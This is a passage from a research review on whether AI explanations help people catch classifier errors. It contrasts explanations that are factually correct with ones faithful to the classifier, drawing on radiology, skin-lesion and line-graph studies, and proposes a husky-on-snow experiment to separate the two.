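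The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the short answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it was not significant in cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong. The study does show that detailed text need not increase over-reliance among specialists. The format mattered more than the amount of text. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

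Designers can also change when the text appears. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting text only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much.

### What these studies show about faithfulness

Nearly all of these experiments vary whether an explanation is factually correct, not whether it names what the classifier used. Kayser and colleagues say so explicitly. Their radiologists could give a sentence 7 out of 7 for describing real signs of pneumonia even if the classifier had responded to a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. Morrison and colleagues counted a sentence as right if it matched a field guide's description of the predicted bird species, regardless of which features the classifier had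 used.

In the skin study, the text could hardly have been faithful to the classifier except by luck, because GPT-4V received a label from a separate classifier and made up a case for it. The text still produced the largest gain in accuracy when the label was right, so such a gain is no evidence that people learned anything about the classifier from an explanation. In the chest X-ray study, the heatmaps came from the classifier's computation, while the sentences imitated radiologists. The heatmaps may have protected people from wrong suggestions because they carried information about the classifier, or only because poor ones looked odd.

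Two studies outside image classification come closer to testing faithfulness. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these "bogus explanations" than when they saw none. So unfaithful text doesn't always persuade, particularly where people have strong intuitions. But no group read faithful explanations, so the study can't show what difference faithfulness would have made.

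Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how faithful the explanations were. They simulated a classifier of line graphs, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph decided the label. Each of 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, they predicted the classifier's label for 20 more. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, with no clear difference between 85% and 100%. Faithfulness therefore seems to matter to users, though small improvements in a faithfulness score may not help them.

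Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only when the highlights were fully faithful, so asking users whether they understand the model is of little help when the explanation is less faithful.

### An experiment to separate truth from faithfulness

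The same approach could work for sentences about photographs. For a classifier that labels dogs "husky" because of snow, an explanation can be true or false of the picture and faithful or unfaithful to the classifier:

| | Names what the classifier used | Names something else |
|---|---|---|
| True of the photograph | "snow on the ground" | "pointed ears" |
| False of the photograph | "snow on the ground", when the classifier has mistaken white sand for snow | "floppy ears" |

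Existing studies mostly compare the rows. To compare the columns, researchers could test faithful explanations against unfaithful ones using two husky classifiers, one known to rely on snow and the other on ears. Participants would study photographs of huskies on snow, which both classifiers label correctly. Half would read that the reason for the label was the snow, and half that it was the ears. Both features appear in every photograph, but each explanation is faithful to only one classifier. Averaging the results over the two classifiers would therefore cancel out any advantage that "pointed ears" has because it sounds more sensible.

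Participants would then see huskies on grass and German shepherds on snow, predict the classifier's label for some, and accept or reject its label for others. If people use the reasons they read, those given faithful sentences should do better on both tasks. If the sentences only increase trust, people should accept as many wrong labels with faithful sentences as with unfaithful ones. Comparing both groups with one that saw only labels would show whether either kind of sentence helps. The animals should be unfamiliar to these participants, since anyone who can recognise a husky doesn't need the classifier. A separate group of experts could show whether knowledge of the animals changes the result.

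The choice of test photographs matters because a faithful explanation won't always help readers judge a single prediction. If every dog in the test stood on snow, the snow classifier's explanation would be "snow on the ground" whether the label was right or wrong. Readers would learn to distrust the classifier but couldn't tell which labels were wrong, so they might reject many correct ones. Researchers should therefore also ask participants whether they would use the classifier on photographs taken in summer.
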